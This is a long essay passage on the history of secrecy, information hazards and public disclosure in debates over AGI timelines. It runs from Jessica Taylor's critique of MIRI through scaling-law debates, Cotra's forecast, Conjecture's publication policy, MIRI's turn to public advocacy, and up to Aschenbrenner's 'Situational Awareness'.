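Taylor probably meant MIRI, judging by her 2021 essays, but the three claims go further than anything in its 2017 and 2018 statements. In 2017 MIRI didn't say that AGI would probably arrive within 20 years. It withheld research because the research might be dangerous, and it never said publicly that its case for short timelines rested on that research. Taylor may have heard the stronger version in private. A MIRI employee who posts as Vaniver, writing in a personal capacity, replied that it was unclear whether she meant MIRI and that it wouldn't be a fair summary if she did.

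The post then explains why people might exaggerate how close AGI is. The simplest motive is money. A project leader who wants a large grant has to argue that the project is worth the money, and an AI project is worth more if AI can succeed soon. Taylor's example is the Human Brain Project, a European research program. Its founder, Henry Markram, predicted in 2009 that a simulated human brain was about ten years away. The program received a very large sum from the European Union but didn't produce a simulated human brain.

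Fear of a rival is another motive. Taylor cites the missile gap, the supposed Soviet missile lead of the late 1950s, and focuses on who in the US gained from the alarm. She calls the gap a lie the US Air Force told to justify more weapons. That is probably too strong, because the Air Force may have believed its own estimates, but it certainly benefited from them.

Taylor's closest precedent in computing is Japan's Fifth Generation project. In 1982 the Japanese government began a ten-year effort to build intelligent machines using computers that ran many logical operations in parallel. In response, American companies formed a research consortium and the US Defense Department started a large program. The Japanese project missed most of its ambitious goals. Taylor heard something similar in conversations about AI risk. People said that DeepMind or China would build AGI soon and carelessly, so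 "we" had to build it first and should discuss the strategy in private.

She also argued that the AI field punishes doubters. Colleagues shunned the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus after he criticized AI research in 1965. When the psychologist Gary Marcus pointed out the limits of deep learning, the method behind most recent AI, prominent researchers answered that everyone already knew this, or that he should offer a solution before complaining. Taylor thought the second answer protected optimism, because it allowed criticism only from people who proposed another route to AGI.

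Her conclusion was narrower than her title suggested. She described pressures that distort what people say about timelines, but did not say that everyone who repeated a short timeline was knowingly lying. She gave no technical argument that AGI was far away, though she said she would have written a different post, or none, if she had found the technical arguments for near-term AGI convincing. In the discussion that followed, she denied reasoning that AGI must be distant because business executives thought it was close. She accepted that some technical details of dangerous technologies should stay secret, but objected to secrecy about strategy.

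### Bias, and its direction

The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander, later a co-author of *AI 2027*, objected to Taylor's use of "scam" for the honest reporting of unconsciously biased reasoning. He expected that she would be offended if he called her a liar and then explained that he only meant she had some bias, like all of us. Taylor answered that she didn't know how consciously Bernie Madoff had lied, but that he had run a pyramid scheme either way. Another commenter noted that Charles Ponzi had started with a plausible idea for making money and may have deceived himself before he deceived his investors.

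Alexander makes the stronger argument about the word "scam." Most readers take it to mean that somebody intends to cheat them, and Taylor had no evidence of intent. But intent matters more to the person accused than to someone deciding whether to believe a forecast. If an organization would announce short timelines whether or not it had good reasons, its announcement is poor evidence, even if the organization is sincere.

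Alexander also thought that someone could write an equally persuasive essay about bias toward long timelines, or in favor of either American political party. He said the profit motive didn't explain why people argued for short timelines, since most of those he knew worked at nonprofits. A commenter replied that nonprofits and universities sell advice, and that a technology with great promise and great dangers is an excellent advertisement for advisers. The point about motives is fair, but it would apply to almost any expert warning.

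Paul Christiano, then an alignment researcher at OpenAI, agreed with Taylor that people should be skeptical of an organization that claims to have secret information showing its own work is vital, and should rely mostly on public evidence. But he disagreed that the AI field favored short timelines. In his experience, academics thought less of people who expected AGI within 20 years than of people who criticized deep learning.

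Victoria Krakovna, who had earlier written about which parts of AI research should be open, agreed with him. She wrote that long timelines were the dominant view among researchers, who associated short ones with hype. Those who remembered the "AI winters", when funding collapsed after inflated promises, feared another. She listed public statements by Geoffrey Hinton, Yann LeCun, Yoshua Bengio and Rodney Brooks that AGI was far away. Zachary Lipton, one of the researchers Taylor had quoted criticizing Marcus, also wrote in to say that he was more skeptical of near-term AGI than Marcus was.

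The incentives may have differed by audience. A founder could raise money by predicting AGI in ten years, while a professor who made the same prediction could lose the respect of colleagues. For professors, the evidence favors Christiano and Krakovna, since the best-known figures in the field were publicly saying the opposite of what Taylor's theory predicts. Her argument works better for companies and for small groups whose funding depends on AGI being urgent. MIRI was such a group, but the research field around it also gave it reputational reasons to predict later dates.

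Six years later, one of the original commenters, who had worked on practical uses of deep learning, admitted they had been far too pessimistic about AI's economic importance. Whatever their incentives, the enthusiasts of 2019 were right that most people underrated AI. This doesn't show that anyone had a sound secret argument, because people could have reached the same view from public trends.

### Critics whom nobody can answer

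Vaniver defended secrecy by comparing AGI to nuclear weapons. Before anyone had built a bomb, a scientist might have had private technical reasons to think one was possible, and discussing the question openly would have had drawbacks. Similarly, someone might expect AGI soon because they think two existing techniques would work well together. Vaniver conceded that if this person stays silent, they may not learn that others have already tried the combination and found that it fails, though private discussion would catch some of those mistakes.

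Another commenter replied that most such reasons are probably wrong, so hiding them achieves little, and Vaniver mostly agreed. The nuclear comparison is weak here because physicists could measure how many neutrons a splitting uranium atom released, which let a small secret group check its reasons. A belief that two techniques will combine into AGI is harder to check without trying to build it.

The comparison shows how secrecy can bias public debate. Vaniver imagined Alice avoiding the subject of biological weapons because she thinks terrorists might listen. A critic who considers her fears overblown then writes an essay explaining that such weapons are very hard to use. If Alice knows an easy method, she won't describe it in reply, because that would do more harm than letting the critic win. Readers may take her silence as a concession. Taylor had said she might not have written her post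 if she believed in short timelines, which suggested to Vaniver that people who doubted short timelines felt free to publish while people who believed in them felt they should keep quiet.

Taylor replied that this might justify hiding a method, but not the general argument for secrecy. She said a person can use historical or hypothetical cases to explain why a topic is dangerous. She called it "frankly absurd" to withhold even the abstract reason on the grounds that it is dangerous too, and would not believe anyone who did so.

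Vaniver thought even this could reveal too much, because people can infer facts about the world from a strategy. The United States justified the Space Shuttle as a way to save money, but outsiders could see that it wouldn't. By Vaniver's account, the Soviet Union concluded that the Americans must have a secret use for it and built a copy to be ready once that use became clear. There was no secret use, but if there had been, the Soviets might have worked it out by asking themselves what the Americans knew.

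### A trusted arbiter

Taylor suggested a way to check whether secret information is dangerous without publishing it. In Taylor's example, Alice has information that she considers dangerous, and Bob doubts her. Alice shows the information to Carol, whom they both trust, and Carol tells Bob how dangerous it is. Taylor said that if Alice refuses this and every other way of supporting her claim, she may still be right, but she should expect her reputation to suffer.

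A technical idea can be dangerous to publish and still be a weak reason to expect AGI within 20 years. It might, for example, make existing systems twice as efficient without helping to solve the hard problems. To settle a dispute about timelines, Carol would have to tell Bob how much the idea changed her own forecast, as well as whether she would publish it.

Vaniver asked whether generally trusted arbiters existed. People often trust Carol because of private information, such as having talked to her and found her sensible, so Bob may be unable to pass his confidence on to anyone else. Taylor agreed that nobody would satisfy everyone, but thought a particular pair could usually find someone they both trusted. That would be enough for Alice and Bob, but an organization that asks the public for donations, or asks governments to act, would need an arbiter whom thousands of strangers trust.

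A commenter with no connection to MIRI raised a different objection. If Alice is honest and correct, Taylor's rule forces her to choose between revealing something dangerous and losing her reputation, simply because she discovered it. Researchers who expect this may start avoiding ideas they couldn't explain in public, a habit Soares's policy was supposed to cure. The objection has some force against demanding that Alice publish her reasons, but much less against using an arbiter, since she then wouldn't have to publish them.

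Carol must understand the secret well enough to judge it, but in 2019 most people who could judge an argument about AGI either worked for a developer or belonged to the circle around MIRI. An arbiter who worked for a developer might use the secret, and one from MIRI's circle might share its assumptions. Still, MIRI's policy allowed something like this, because Soares wanted to keep the option of sharing particular findings with other closed safety groups. Arbiters became more practical once there were independent evaluators such as METR, which now reviews AI companies' unpublished evidence.

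### Taylor's account of 2021, and MIRI's

Taylor's 2019 post discussed secrecy in general terms, and her October 2021 essay described her own experience. She wrote that while she was at MIRI, people discouraged her from publishing an estimate of when AI would arrive. They told her that a real conversation about the subject among "rationalists", the online community around Yudkowsky's writings, would bring AI sooner and make it more dangerous. She later published similar forecasting work and invited readers to judge for themselves how dangerous it was.

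This goes further than the policy Soares announced. The post would have contained a forecast an outsider could have made and no MIRI research results, so the worry must have been about the conversation it might start. In the terms of Bostrom's paper, the post was at most an attention hazard. Some readers of the essay defended the worry in an exchange about whether talk of short timelines had encouraged research on larger models. Others thought a bare date was harmless and that only a specific, neglected route to AGI was worth hiding.

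Taylor also remembered a rule that researchers should not ask one another what they were working on, because anyone with a secret project would then have to admit it. They were supposed to go to Soares, who would connect people with similar projects. She thought the rule protected almost nothing, since knowing who has a secret reveals very little about AI. Soares instead remembered that several researchers had wanted closed projects and kept getting stuck on how much privacy each one needed, so he told them to come to him if they were having trouble.

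In a follow-up essay, *Occupational Infohazards*, Taylor wrote that Soares had told her the pieces needed for AGI were probably already available and only needed putting together. She recalled that he refused to say how and encouraged her to work it out herself. This is the closest her account comes to describing a secret reason for short timelines. But Soares replied that he hadn't meant to call it probable, and Taylor added his correction to the essay. He remembered that she was arguing AGI would not arrive in their lifetimes, and that he answered in exasperation that, for all anyone knew, researchers had already published the missing insights. In his version, he had no secret and was only pointing out that a confident forecast of long timelines needs evidence too.

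Both essays are mainly about Taylor's severe mental health crisis in late 2017, which she attributes partly to the secrecy around her. Others disputed her explanation of its causes. She and Soares were also recalling conversations from four years earlier, and one commenter thought her summaries were more likely than not to misstate what people had meant. The claim that people discouraged a timelines post doesn't depend on these details, and several commenters on it found the reasoning plausible or shared it. It remains uncertain whether MIRI as an institution held this view or only some of the people there did.

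Her strongest criticism is that MIRI asked donors and employees to accept extraordinary claims about its importance while withholding the information they needed to check those claims. By her account, it also withheld the information they needed to check whether this secrecy was justified. That second charge is not quite fair as a criticism of the research policy, because Soares had published his general reasons in 2018. It is fairer as a criticism of the advice about timelines, for which MIRI had published no comparable explanation.

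A MIRI employee later said, in a discussion with a prospective donor, that people slightly overrated the fear of speeding up AI as a motive for MIRI's secrecy. MIRI had adopted closed-by-default research for that reason, but it published few complete lists of its outputs and spending because it wanted the freedom to try unusual projects without justifying each one. This matches Soares's original list, in which most of the reasons concerned speed and concentration. By 2022, before MIRI turned to public advocacy, its staff were also working to share more of their thinking.

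In December 2020 Soares wrote that the private research program begun in 2017 had largely failed. Nobody can say whether outside criticism would have saved it, since most new research programs fail. But donors and potential critics waited about three years to learn that the ideas that most excited MIRI's leaders were not working. This delay was one of the results of the experiment that Clark had wanted to see.

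### How much to believe

Outsiders can't examine a secret argument, but they can ask how likely an organization would be to claim to have one if it didn't. Under Bayes' rule, the claim multiplies the odds that the organization has a sound argument by the probability of making the claim if the argument is sound, divided by the probability of making it if no sound argument exists.

Suppose Bob starts with a 20 percent belief that an organization has a sound secret argument for AGI within 20 years. If it does, he thinks there is a 60 percent chance that it would say so. His conclusion then depends on how likely it would be to say so anyway, through bias, honest error or deceit (all the numbers are invented):

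| Chance of the claim without a sound argument | Bob's belief after hearing the claim |
|---|---|
| 60% | 20% |
| 30% | 33% |
| 10% | 60% |

In the first row, the organization is equally likely to make the claim whether or not the argument exists, so Bob learns nothing. In the second, the claim is twice as likely if the argument exists, so the odds go from 1:4 to 2:4, a probability of 33 percent.

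Bob's timeline moves less than this. Suppose he would give AGI within 20 years a 70 percent chance if the argument is sound and 30 percent if it isn't. Before he hears the claim, his overall probability is 0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.3, or 38 percent. In the second row of the table, it rises to 43 percent. The claim gives him some reason to change his plans, but much less than the argument itself might.

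Taylor's post can be read as a case for the first row, since funding and fear would lead an organization to make the claim regardless. However, MIRI expected its secrecy to make fundraising harder, which is some evidence against going that far, since an organization that only wanted money would have had a reason to avoid secrecy. But donors who believe AGI is close may give more, so it isn't clear which effect was larger.

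Agreement among insiders is weaker evidence than it appears. One person in the community told Taylor that if she doubted AGI was coming soon, she must think she was better than Yudkowsky at judging whose reasoning to trust. If ten employees believe a secret argument because they defer to the same leader, their agreement is little stronger evidence than one person's endorsement.

An arbiter helps only if she would reject a bad argument. Suppose Bob is initially 33 percent confident that the argument is sound, and Carol endorses 80 percent of sound arguments and 20 percent of unsound ones. Her endorsement is then four times as likely if the argument is sound, and it raises Bob's confidence to 67 percent. If she shares the organization's assumptions and would endorse 60 percent of unsound arguments, his confidence rises only to 40 percent.

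Alice won't answer her critics if her reasons are dangerous to share, and she can't if she has none, so Bob can learn very little from her silence. Taylor pointed out that people with secret knowledge have other ways to demonstrate it. Mathematicians in the 15th and 16th centuries won public contests with methods they kept secret. Forecasters can do the equivalent by betting, and Taylor complained that MIRI's leaders made no bets based on what they implied they knew. A bet on AGI itself is unattractive to someone who expects AGI to be a catastrophe, because the winnings would arrive too late to use. They could instead bet on what AI systems will be able to do in two years, although a very specific bet could give away the technique.

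A record of precise AGI forecasts would also have helped, because outsiders could have compared them with MIRI's later estimates. In its 2017 strategy update, MIRI gave only a "medium-to-high probability" that AGI would not arrive by 2035, although it reported numerical predictions about its own research. Soares had predicted MIRI's progress in five areas on a scale from 1 to 5, and by MIRI's own grading, five of the ten predictions for 2015 and 2016 were exactly right.

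## 2020–2024: from guarded talk about scaling to public warnings

In May 2020 OpenAI published a paper on GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. It was more than 100 times larger than its predecessor, GPT-2, and worked in much the same way. In *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern recalls that most readers scoffed at the waste of training such a large model for moderate gains on benchmarks. Within two years, several organizations had built their own versions.

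Gwern saw GPT-3 as evidence for the scaling hypothesis, the claim that larger models trained with more computing power will keep gaining general ability without new fundamental ideas. This goes further than the scaling laws that OpenAI researchers had published in January 2020, which describe how a model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the next piece of text, falls as the model, its training data and its computing budget grow. In the original version, loss is roughly proportional to computing power raised to the power −0.05, so ten times the computing power cuts the loss by about 11 percent and a thousand times cuts it by about 29 percent. The laws don't predict which abilities a model will have at a given loss, so the scaling hypothesis depends on the added assumption that general ability will increase as loss falls.

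Before GPT-3, a forecaster could usually give general reasons for expecting AGI soon without describing how to build it. Someone who believed the scaling hypothesis expected AGI soon because they thought bigger versions of GPT-3 would get there, so explaining the forecast also meant describing how to build AGI. The method was already public, so repeating it was at most what Bostrom calls an attention hazard. But most developers didn't yet believe it would work, and a persuasive forecast might change their minds.

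In July 2020 a user of the forum LessWrong posted a question about whether the world was in an "AI overhang", meaning that companies could already build something far more powerful and hadn't noticed. GPT-3 had cost a few million dollars to train, by outside estimates, and the largest technology companies could afford to spend hundreds of times more. A moderator featured the post, and a reader asked what had convinced the moderator that it wasn't an information hazard.

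The moderator answered that many people in machine learning already held this view, so a few more believers would make little difference. A good summary could help people coordinate, because they would know that others had seen the same argument. The post also stressed safety more than the next one like it probably would. It had already spread on Hacker News, a site popular with programmers, while featuring it would mainly bring it to readers who cared about safety.

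The last point is a good reason to feature an already popular post, but it doesn't show that publishing the post was wise. The claim that someone else would soon have written a worse version is also hard to check, and people could use it to excuse publishing almost anything.

### Cotra's draft report

That September Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy, released a draft of a much longer forecast. She put it in an online folder and invited LessWrong readers to comment. She asked them not to share it widely without context, for example by posting the main graphs on social media, because it might contain errors and didn't yet represent the foundation's official view. Neither reason concerned the risk of speeding up AI.

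Cotra was forecasting "transformative AI", which would change the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She first estimated how much computation it would take to train such a system, using several biological comparisons. One was the computation a human brain performs while a person grows up, and another was the computation evolution needed to produce the human brain. She then projected when someone could afford that much computation, as hardware got cheaper, algorithms improved and budgets grew.

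*Concerns with BioAnchors Timelines* reports that the human-lifetime comparison gave a 50 percent chance of transformative AI by 2032, and the evolution comparison gave the same chance by 2090. The lifetime comparison also implied a 22 percent chance that existing computing power was already enough. The critique counts the absence of transformative AI against that comparison. This is weak evidence, because an outcome with a 22 percent chance usually doesn't happen, and nobody had yet tried to build the system that way.

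Cotra's colleague Holden Karnofsky (2021), in *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, agreed with most of the specific criticisms he had heard but still found the method useful for setting limits on when transformative AI might arrive. Critics could dispute each of Cotra's assumptions, which they could not do with the reasons MIRI had kept private. But her framework also implied that computing power was the main thing to buy, and a company with large data centers could have concluded that it was well placed to build such AI. OpenAI's papers, published several months earlier, already contained much the same information for such companies.

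### The 2021 exchange

In October 2021, LessWrong readers debated Taylor's claim in *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR* that people had discouraged her from publishing a timelines estimate. One reader asked whether anyone actually believed that such a post could make AI arrive sooner, and suspected that the effect would be negligible compared with the benefit to safety researchers.

A defender of the worry said that talk of short timelines had sped up AI progress, though the effect wasn't huge. The defender thought such talk had some influence on research into scaling laws, which in turn had some influence on OpenAI's decision to scale its models aggressively, and that this decision sped up progress "by a decent amount". The defender still guessed that public discussion had done more good than harm, but wouldn't call someone crazy for concluding the opposite. The defender had also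 come to think over the years that more of the important people in AI read LessWrong than one might expect.

A skeptic replied that this might have been a reason for caution in 2017, but that by 2021 it was too late. The defender disagreed, saying that most AI companies still didn't take the scaling hypothesis seriously, so many more could still adopt it. Another reader added that it could be too late in one case but not in others.

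The skeptic then separated two kinds of statement. "Timelines are short" seemed harmless on a forum. "Timelines are short because the path to AGI is X" could be a problem in either of two cases:

- X is an obscure line of research.
- X is well known but not widely accepted, as the scaling hypothesis was, and the post adds new evidence or good new arguments for it.

Outside those cases the skeptic saw no problem, arguing that an executive who still wasn't betting on scale after GPT-2, GPT-3 and everything Gwern had written would hardly change course because of one more forum post. The skeptic was more cautious about a prominent op-ed in which a famous AI researcher or politician announced that a focused project could build AGI today, because it could contribute to a worldwide sprint to build it.

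This distinction depends on the audience and on how much the writer adds, which is better than asking whether timelines as such are hazardous. But the posts that count as dangerous under it, those with new evidence or good arguments, are also the ones from which other forecasters would learn the most.

Someone else gave an example from music. In about 2014, this commenter noticed that a song plotted by frequency is basically an image, so tools for altering pictures might also work on songs. The first similar paper the commenter knew of appeared in 2018. Posting the idea might have led to that paper sooner, or the idea might have been bad, or nobody might have acted on it. The commenter added that the higher the stakes of an idea, the more a forecaster needs to know whether it is right.

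### Where the scaling laws came from

The published history supports some parts of the defender's story better than others. The connection between scaling laws and OpenAI's larger models is well supported. *Just pivot to AI*, an essay written after ChatGPT's release, quotes an account by Anthropic, the AI company that several former OpenAI researchers founded in 2021. According to Anthropic, members of its future founding team developed scaling laws in 2019 and showed that larger models trained on more data improved predictably. The same group later led the work on GPT-3.

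The link from forum discussions to scaling laws is much weaker. Researchers at the Chinese company Baidu had already reported in 2017 that errors fell predictably with more training data in translation, speech recognition and other tasks. Dario Amodei, who later worked on scaling laws at OpenAI, has traced his belief in scaling to speech-recognition experiments at Baidu in 2014. The idea could therefore have come from experiments alone.

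Forum discussion could still have influenced the researchers' motivation. Several OpenAI researchers knew the AI safety community well, and people who think AGI might be close have more reason to study what happens when models grow. Researchers rarely give such reasons in scientific papers. The claim that forum discussion had "some effect" is plausible, but there is no good evidence that it sped up progress by a decent amount.

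The skeptic's claim that one more post wouldn't persuade a reluctant executive has held up better. According to *Just pivot to AI*, DeepMind had thought that AGI would need a significant number of fundamental advances, and Meta's AI researchers didn't take scaling seriously as a route beyond human intelligence until after ChatGPT. If that is right, the defender was correct that important companies were still unconvinced in 2021, but ChatGPT changed their minds after years of essays had failed to.

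Public work on scaling also let outsiders find mistakes. In 2018 OpenAI reported that the computing power used in the largest training runs was doubling every 3.4 months, or growing more than elevenfold a year. Some people extrapolated that a single run would cost about $1 trillion by 2025, and that progress would therefore stall unless AGI came first. Later estimates put the doubling time at 6 to 10 months, or growth of 2.3 to 4 times a year, which removed the reason to expect a stall in 2025.

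In 2022 DeepMind researchers showed that the original scaling laws had led developers to make their models too large and train them on too little data. From this correction, forecasters learned that computing power produced more progress than they had thought, but every developer who read the paper also learned how to get a better model for the same money.

### Conjecture and the limits of technical secrecy

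Conjecture, an AI safety company founded in London in 2022, adopted a policy much like the one MIRI had announced in 2018. Conjecture would not publish its models by default, but might release some case by case. Its chief executive, Connor Leahy, had helped found EleutherAI, a volunteer group that built open-source language models. He said that EleutherAI had never released everything either, and would not have released a model of unprecedented size, but that information was hard to contain in such an open community.

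Leahy thought that practical alignment research would almost certainly produce ways to make AI more capable. Making a model follow its users' intentions can remove one of the main obstacles to using it. He wanted publication to be a deliberate decision, but not to make it as difficult as possible. Conjecture planned to ask alignment researchers outside the company whether it should publish each piece of work. This resembles Taylor's proposal for a trusted arbiter, although Conjecture would choose the arbiters.

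*Seth Herd's Shortform* argues against this kind of secrecy mostly on the grounds that people working on AI capabilities outnumber those working on alignment by more than ten to one. Some of the capabilities researchers are also extremely smart. Herd thinks it very unlikely that a given alignment researcher has found a key idea that all of them have missed and will go on missing for long.

That is a good reason for one researcher not to worry much about one idea, but a policy covers many ideas. If an organization has 100 ideas, each with an independent 1 percent chance of being important and new (the numbers are invented), there is a 63 percent chance that at least one is. Publishing that idea might still bring the discovery forward by only a few months. How much that matters depends on how close AGI is and what safety researchers would have done with the time.

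Conjecture's policy covered research and models, and didn't stop Leahy from warning about AGI in public. Some individual forecasters made a similar distinction. *Why I think strong general AI is coming soon* gave a median forecast of about 2030 and the general observations behind it, but deliberately left out some technical details. One of the observations is that a model like GPT-3 does a fixed amount of computation each time it runs and keeps no learnable memory of its earlier internal states. This helps explain why GPT-3 couldn't divide large numbers in one step. Even this general explanation hints at what developers might add, but by then it probably told them little they didn't know, because researchers had already published ways to make models work through a problem in several written steps.

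### Advice against publicity

In December 2022 Siméon Campos, who worked on AI governance, published a list of strategies that would make more sense if AGI arrived before 2030 and others that would make more sense if it came later. For the earlier case, he advised against publicizing AGI risk to the general public. He worried that a government might learn only that AI was powerful and start its own AGI project sooner. If AGI was further away, governments would learn about its power anyway, so warnings would do less additional harm.

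Campos was 60 percent confident that avoiding publicity was a more promising strategy in the early case than in the later one, the lowest figure for any strategy on the list. He also gave a 70 percent chance that national policy would have no strong positive effect if AGI came before 2030, because public opinion and legislation change slowly. Publicity therefore had little to offer in his early scenario, and it could attract a new and very rich competitor.

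The advice had exceptions. Campos favored outreach to scientists, and he thought talking about accidents was probably a good strategy once governments were already discussing AGI.

A novelist who was about to publish a book about AI risk objected that anyone capable of building AGI was already trying to, citing Vladimir Putin's 2017 remark that the leader in AI would rule the world. Campos doubted that Putin had meant AGI, and another commenter pointed out that Putin had been speaking to schoolchildren. Campos also said that very few people at a recent industry summit had heard of GPT-3. He thought the largest training runs cost no more than $200 million, while a country like France could spend $50 billion.

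Campos mainly feared that a government would accept the warning and race anyway. Officials understand misuse more easily than accidents, so they might conclude that their country had to build safe AGI before China built a bad one. Even officials who understood the danger of accidents might overestimate their own competence.

The novelist's better argument was that nobody can warn scientists without the public hearing too, because journalists read scientific papers and simplify them. Another commenter expected governments to become central as AI advanced, whether or not anyone alerted them. The precedent was cyber weapons. In the 1990s many people expected private companies to dominate that field, but the major states now fund and direct it.

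One reader also objected to planning around a single timeline. Someone who gives AGI a 40 percent chance of arriving before 2030 has to decide whether to stay silent without knowing when it will arrive. For silence to be worthwhile, its benefit if AGI comes early has to outweigh the harm of an unprepared public if it comes late. Campos replied that large funders should consider the whole distribution, but that individuals usually find it impractical to plan for more than one case.

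### After ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, and millions of people could soon see for themselves what a large language model could do. *Just pivot to AI* says the secret was out. Officials were now going to hear about powerful AI from someone, so Campos's exception began to apply.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that before ChatGPT public warnings would have raised the chance of a government taking AGI seriously within three years from 20 to 50 percent, and that afterwards they would have raised it only from 85 to 90 percent. The effect of the warnings falls from 30 percentage points to 5, so staying silent after ChatGPT did much less to prevent a race. Without warnings, officials would probably still learn that AI was powerful, but mostly from people selling it, and they would not hear about the danger.

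Later that December Katja Grace, a co-founder of the forecasting project AI Impacts, argued that people who feared AI should think seriously about slowing it down. Many had dismissed the idea as hopeless or too hostile toward AI developers. Grace replied that societies have often held back valuable technologies. They have barely pursued human cloning, for example, and early genetic engineers paused some of their own experiments. She also questioned whether AI had to be an arms race. If building AGI would probably kill everyone, including the winner, a developer who understood this would have a selfish reason to stop. This is a reason to discuss the danger publicly, since developers can only respond to a danger they have heard about.

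In an open letter in March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from powerful technologies, asked laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The signatories included Yoshua Bengio, who had earlier said that AGI was far away, and Gary Marcus, who remained skeptical of deep learning. In May the heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic joined hundreds of researchers and public figures in signing a one-sentence statement organized by the Center for AI Safety. They called for reducing the risk of extinction from AI to be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

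Neither statement gave a date for AGI, so people with very different timelines could sign them without risking embarrassment over a failed forecast. But the statements gave governments no indication of how much time they had.

Some supporters of early AGI thought a pause could make things worse. Altman had argued that it was safer for AGI to arrive soon and develop gradually than to arrive late and develop suddenly. If developers stopped for ten years while chips became cheaper, someone could then make a huge leap at once. This is the overhang argument from 2020, used here to oppose a pause. It is weaker against a pause that also restricts the supply of chips, or one that gives safety research time to advance.

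By the end of 2023, writers could discuss scaling at length with little fear of revealing secrets. In *Will scaling work?*, Patel (2023) set out the cases for and against the scaling hypothesis. He saw reason to expect AI that could automate most cognitive labor by 2040 or much sooner if scaling continued to work, and he expected a much longer and harder path if it failed.

### Too successful too soon

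Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher who studies catastrophic risks, worried in 2023 that the warnings might have succeeded too early. He thought it most likely that dangerous AI was more than 10 years away, and perhaps more than 20 or 30, but media coverage was leaving his colleagues outside the field with the impression that it was very close. Geoffrey Hinton had publicly said 5 to 20 years, sometimes without caveats.

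Ó hÉigeartaigh imagined the public looking back from 2028. AI would have brought benefits and some ordinary harms, but no catastrophe, and the scientists and politicians who had warned of extinction would look silly. Those politicians would be reluctant to risk their reputations again, just when the real danger might be beginning. He didn't think raising the alarm had been a mistake, since a warning might have to come decades early to do any good. But he wanted people to say clearly that nobody knew when the danger would arrive and that it could well be more than ten years off. He also recommended working with researchers who studied AI's present harms, because they would probably look right in five years.

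Even a careful forecast can cause this problem, because people who remember a 20 percent chance of AGI within five years as a firm prediction will count it as a false alarm if AGI hasn't arrived by then.

A commenter replied that AI would be doing impressive things by 2033 even if transformative AI were 20 or 30 years away, so few people would think the warnings had been foolish. Ó hÉigeartaigh called this a strong counterargument. Another reader worried that if people enjoyed using AI and saw no large disasters, they might decide that the "doomers" had tried to slow down something wonderful. AI has improved quickly since then, which supports the first reply, but the second depends on whether people notice harm.

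Others thought advocates should say less about dates. Holly Elmore, who campaigns for a pause in AI development, wrote in *Enough about AI timelines* (2025) that timelines create panic and invite people to quibble with the forecast instead of facing the evidence. Toner has made a related point about vocabulary. She likes the vagueness of "human-level AI" because it prompts people to ask "human-level at what?", whereas "AGI" sounds more precise than it is. Both approaches help with a general audience, but an official choosing between a two-year and a ten-year program still needs some estimate of the time available.

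### Candor with officials, and MIRI's turn to advocacy

Some people in AI safety had kept their real expectations from officials to seem moderate. In October 2023 Leahy and his Conjecture colleague Gabriel Alfour called this lying. They argued that people who privately thought AGI development should stop but publicly asked for something milder were making it harder for everyone else to call for a stop.

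The charge of deception is too broad if it covers everything an adviser leaves out. A researcher who declines to describe a technical route isn't deceiving anyone, provided the official knows that something is missing. But if the official asks how long there is to prepare, an adviser who expects AGI in five years and answers as though it were decades away is being deceptive. If ten advisers do this, the official sees ten experts agreeing on a view that none of them holds. An adviser who worries about starting a race could decline to answer, or give an honest date and spend most of the meeting on the danger.

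MIRI had been growing more open since 2021. That November it published *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions*, a partly redacted transcript of a private chat with mostly anonymous participants. The introduction quoted Soares as giving about an 85 percent chance that AGI would arrive by 2070, a much more precise forecast than MIRI had given in 2017. One of his reasons, which revealed nothing secret, was that AI had probably come further since 1970 than it still had to go.

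In March 2023 Yudkowsky called in *TIME* magazine for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large training runs. The skeptic had worried in 2021 about prominent op-eds telling governments that they could build AGI, but Yudkowsky was telling them to stop it. According to MIRI, the op-ed was the magazine's most visited page for a week.

MIRI's new chief executive, Malo Bourgon, explained the institute's change of strategy in January 2024. Its priorities were now, in order, an international agreement to halt progress toward AI smarter than humans, public communication, and research. MIRI's leaders thought alignment research was progressing far too slowly to prevent human extinction. The public and officials had also responded better than the leaders expected. At a Senate forum that Bourgon attended in 2023, the majority leader, Chuck Schumer, opened by asking the participants for their probability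 of doom. Bourgon still thought policy efforts were very unlikely to succeed, but that every other plan he knew of was even less likely to.

He also published a timeline. In a poll of most of MIRI's researchers in late 2023, the median forecast was 9 years until AGI and the mean was 14.6 years, pulled up by one researcher's answer of 52 years.

The new strategy didn't require MIRI to publish the research it had withheld. Nothing in the date, danger and policy it was publicizing revealed how to build AGI. Bourgon described honesty as a good default and as a way to bring ideas that had seemed extreme into ordinary political debate.

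There was some disagreement inside MIRI. One staff member thought the institute should concentrate on technical work that could support safety standards, and expected persuading AI companies to achieve more than regulation over the next one to three years. Some outside readers doubted that researchers could become effective lobbyists. One predicted that MIRI would gain little political influence but would discourage people from doing technical research. Another complained that MIRI published its views mostly on blogs, where few readers had the expertise to judge them. A defender answered that academic publishing was 10 to 100 times slower than writing for the media, and that forum posts reached decision-makers surprisingly often.

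People had become much more willing to state short timelines than to explain them. In late 2024 a LessWrong user wrote that many people on the site now expected AGI within about five years, and that they often gave only one of three reasons. Some said they had thought about it a lot but wouldn't explain, some said it felt intuitive given recent progress, and others said that people at companies like OpenAI and Anthropic seemed to believe it.

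## 2024–2025: "Situational Awareness" and the case for a government AGI project

Unlike most people who expected AGI within a few years, Leopold Aschenbrenner explained why at length. He had worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team, which was looking for ways to control AI much smarter than humans, until the company fired him in April 2024. He said he had asked outside experts to comment on a safety document and OpenAI treated this as a leak (The New Atlantis, *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*). That June he published *Situational Awareness* (Aschenbrenner, 2024), 165 pages of essays, online. He called AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible" and thought that perhaps a few hundred people, most of them in San Francisco, understood what was coming. He said he had relied on public information, his own ideas, general knowledge of the field and San Francisco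 gossip, so readers didn't have to trust secret evidence from OpenAI.

Campos and others had worried that publicity would draw governments into a race. Aschenbrenner wanted to draw the US government in, and soon.

### From GPT-4 to 2027

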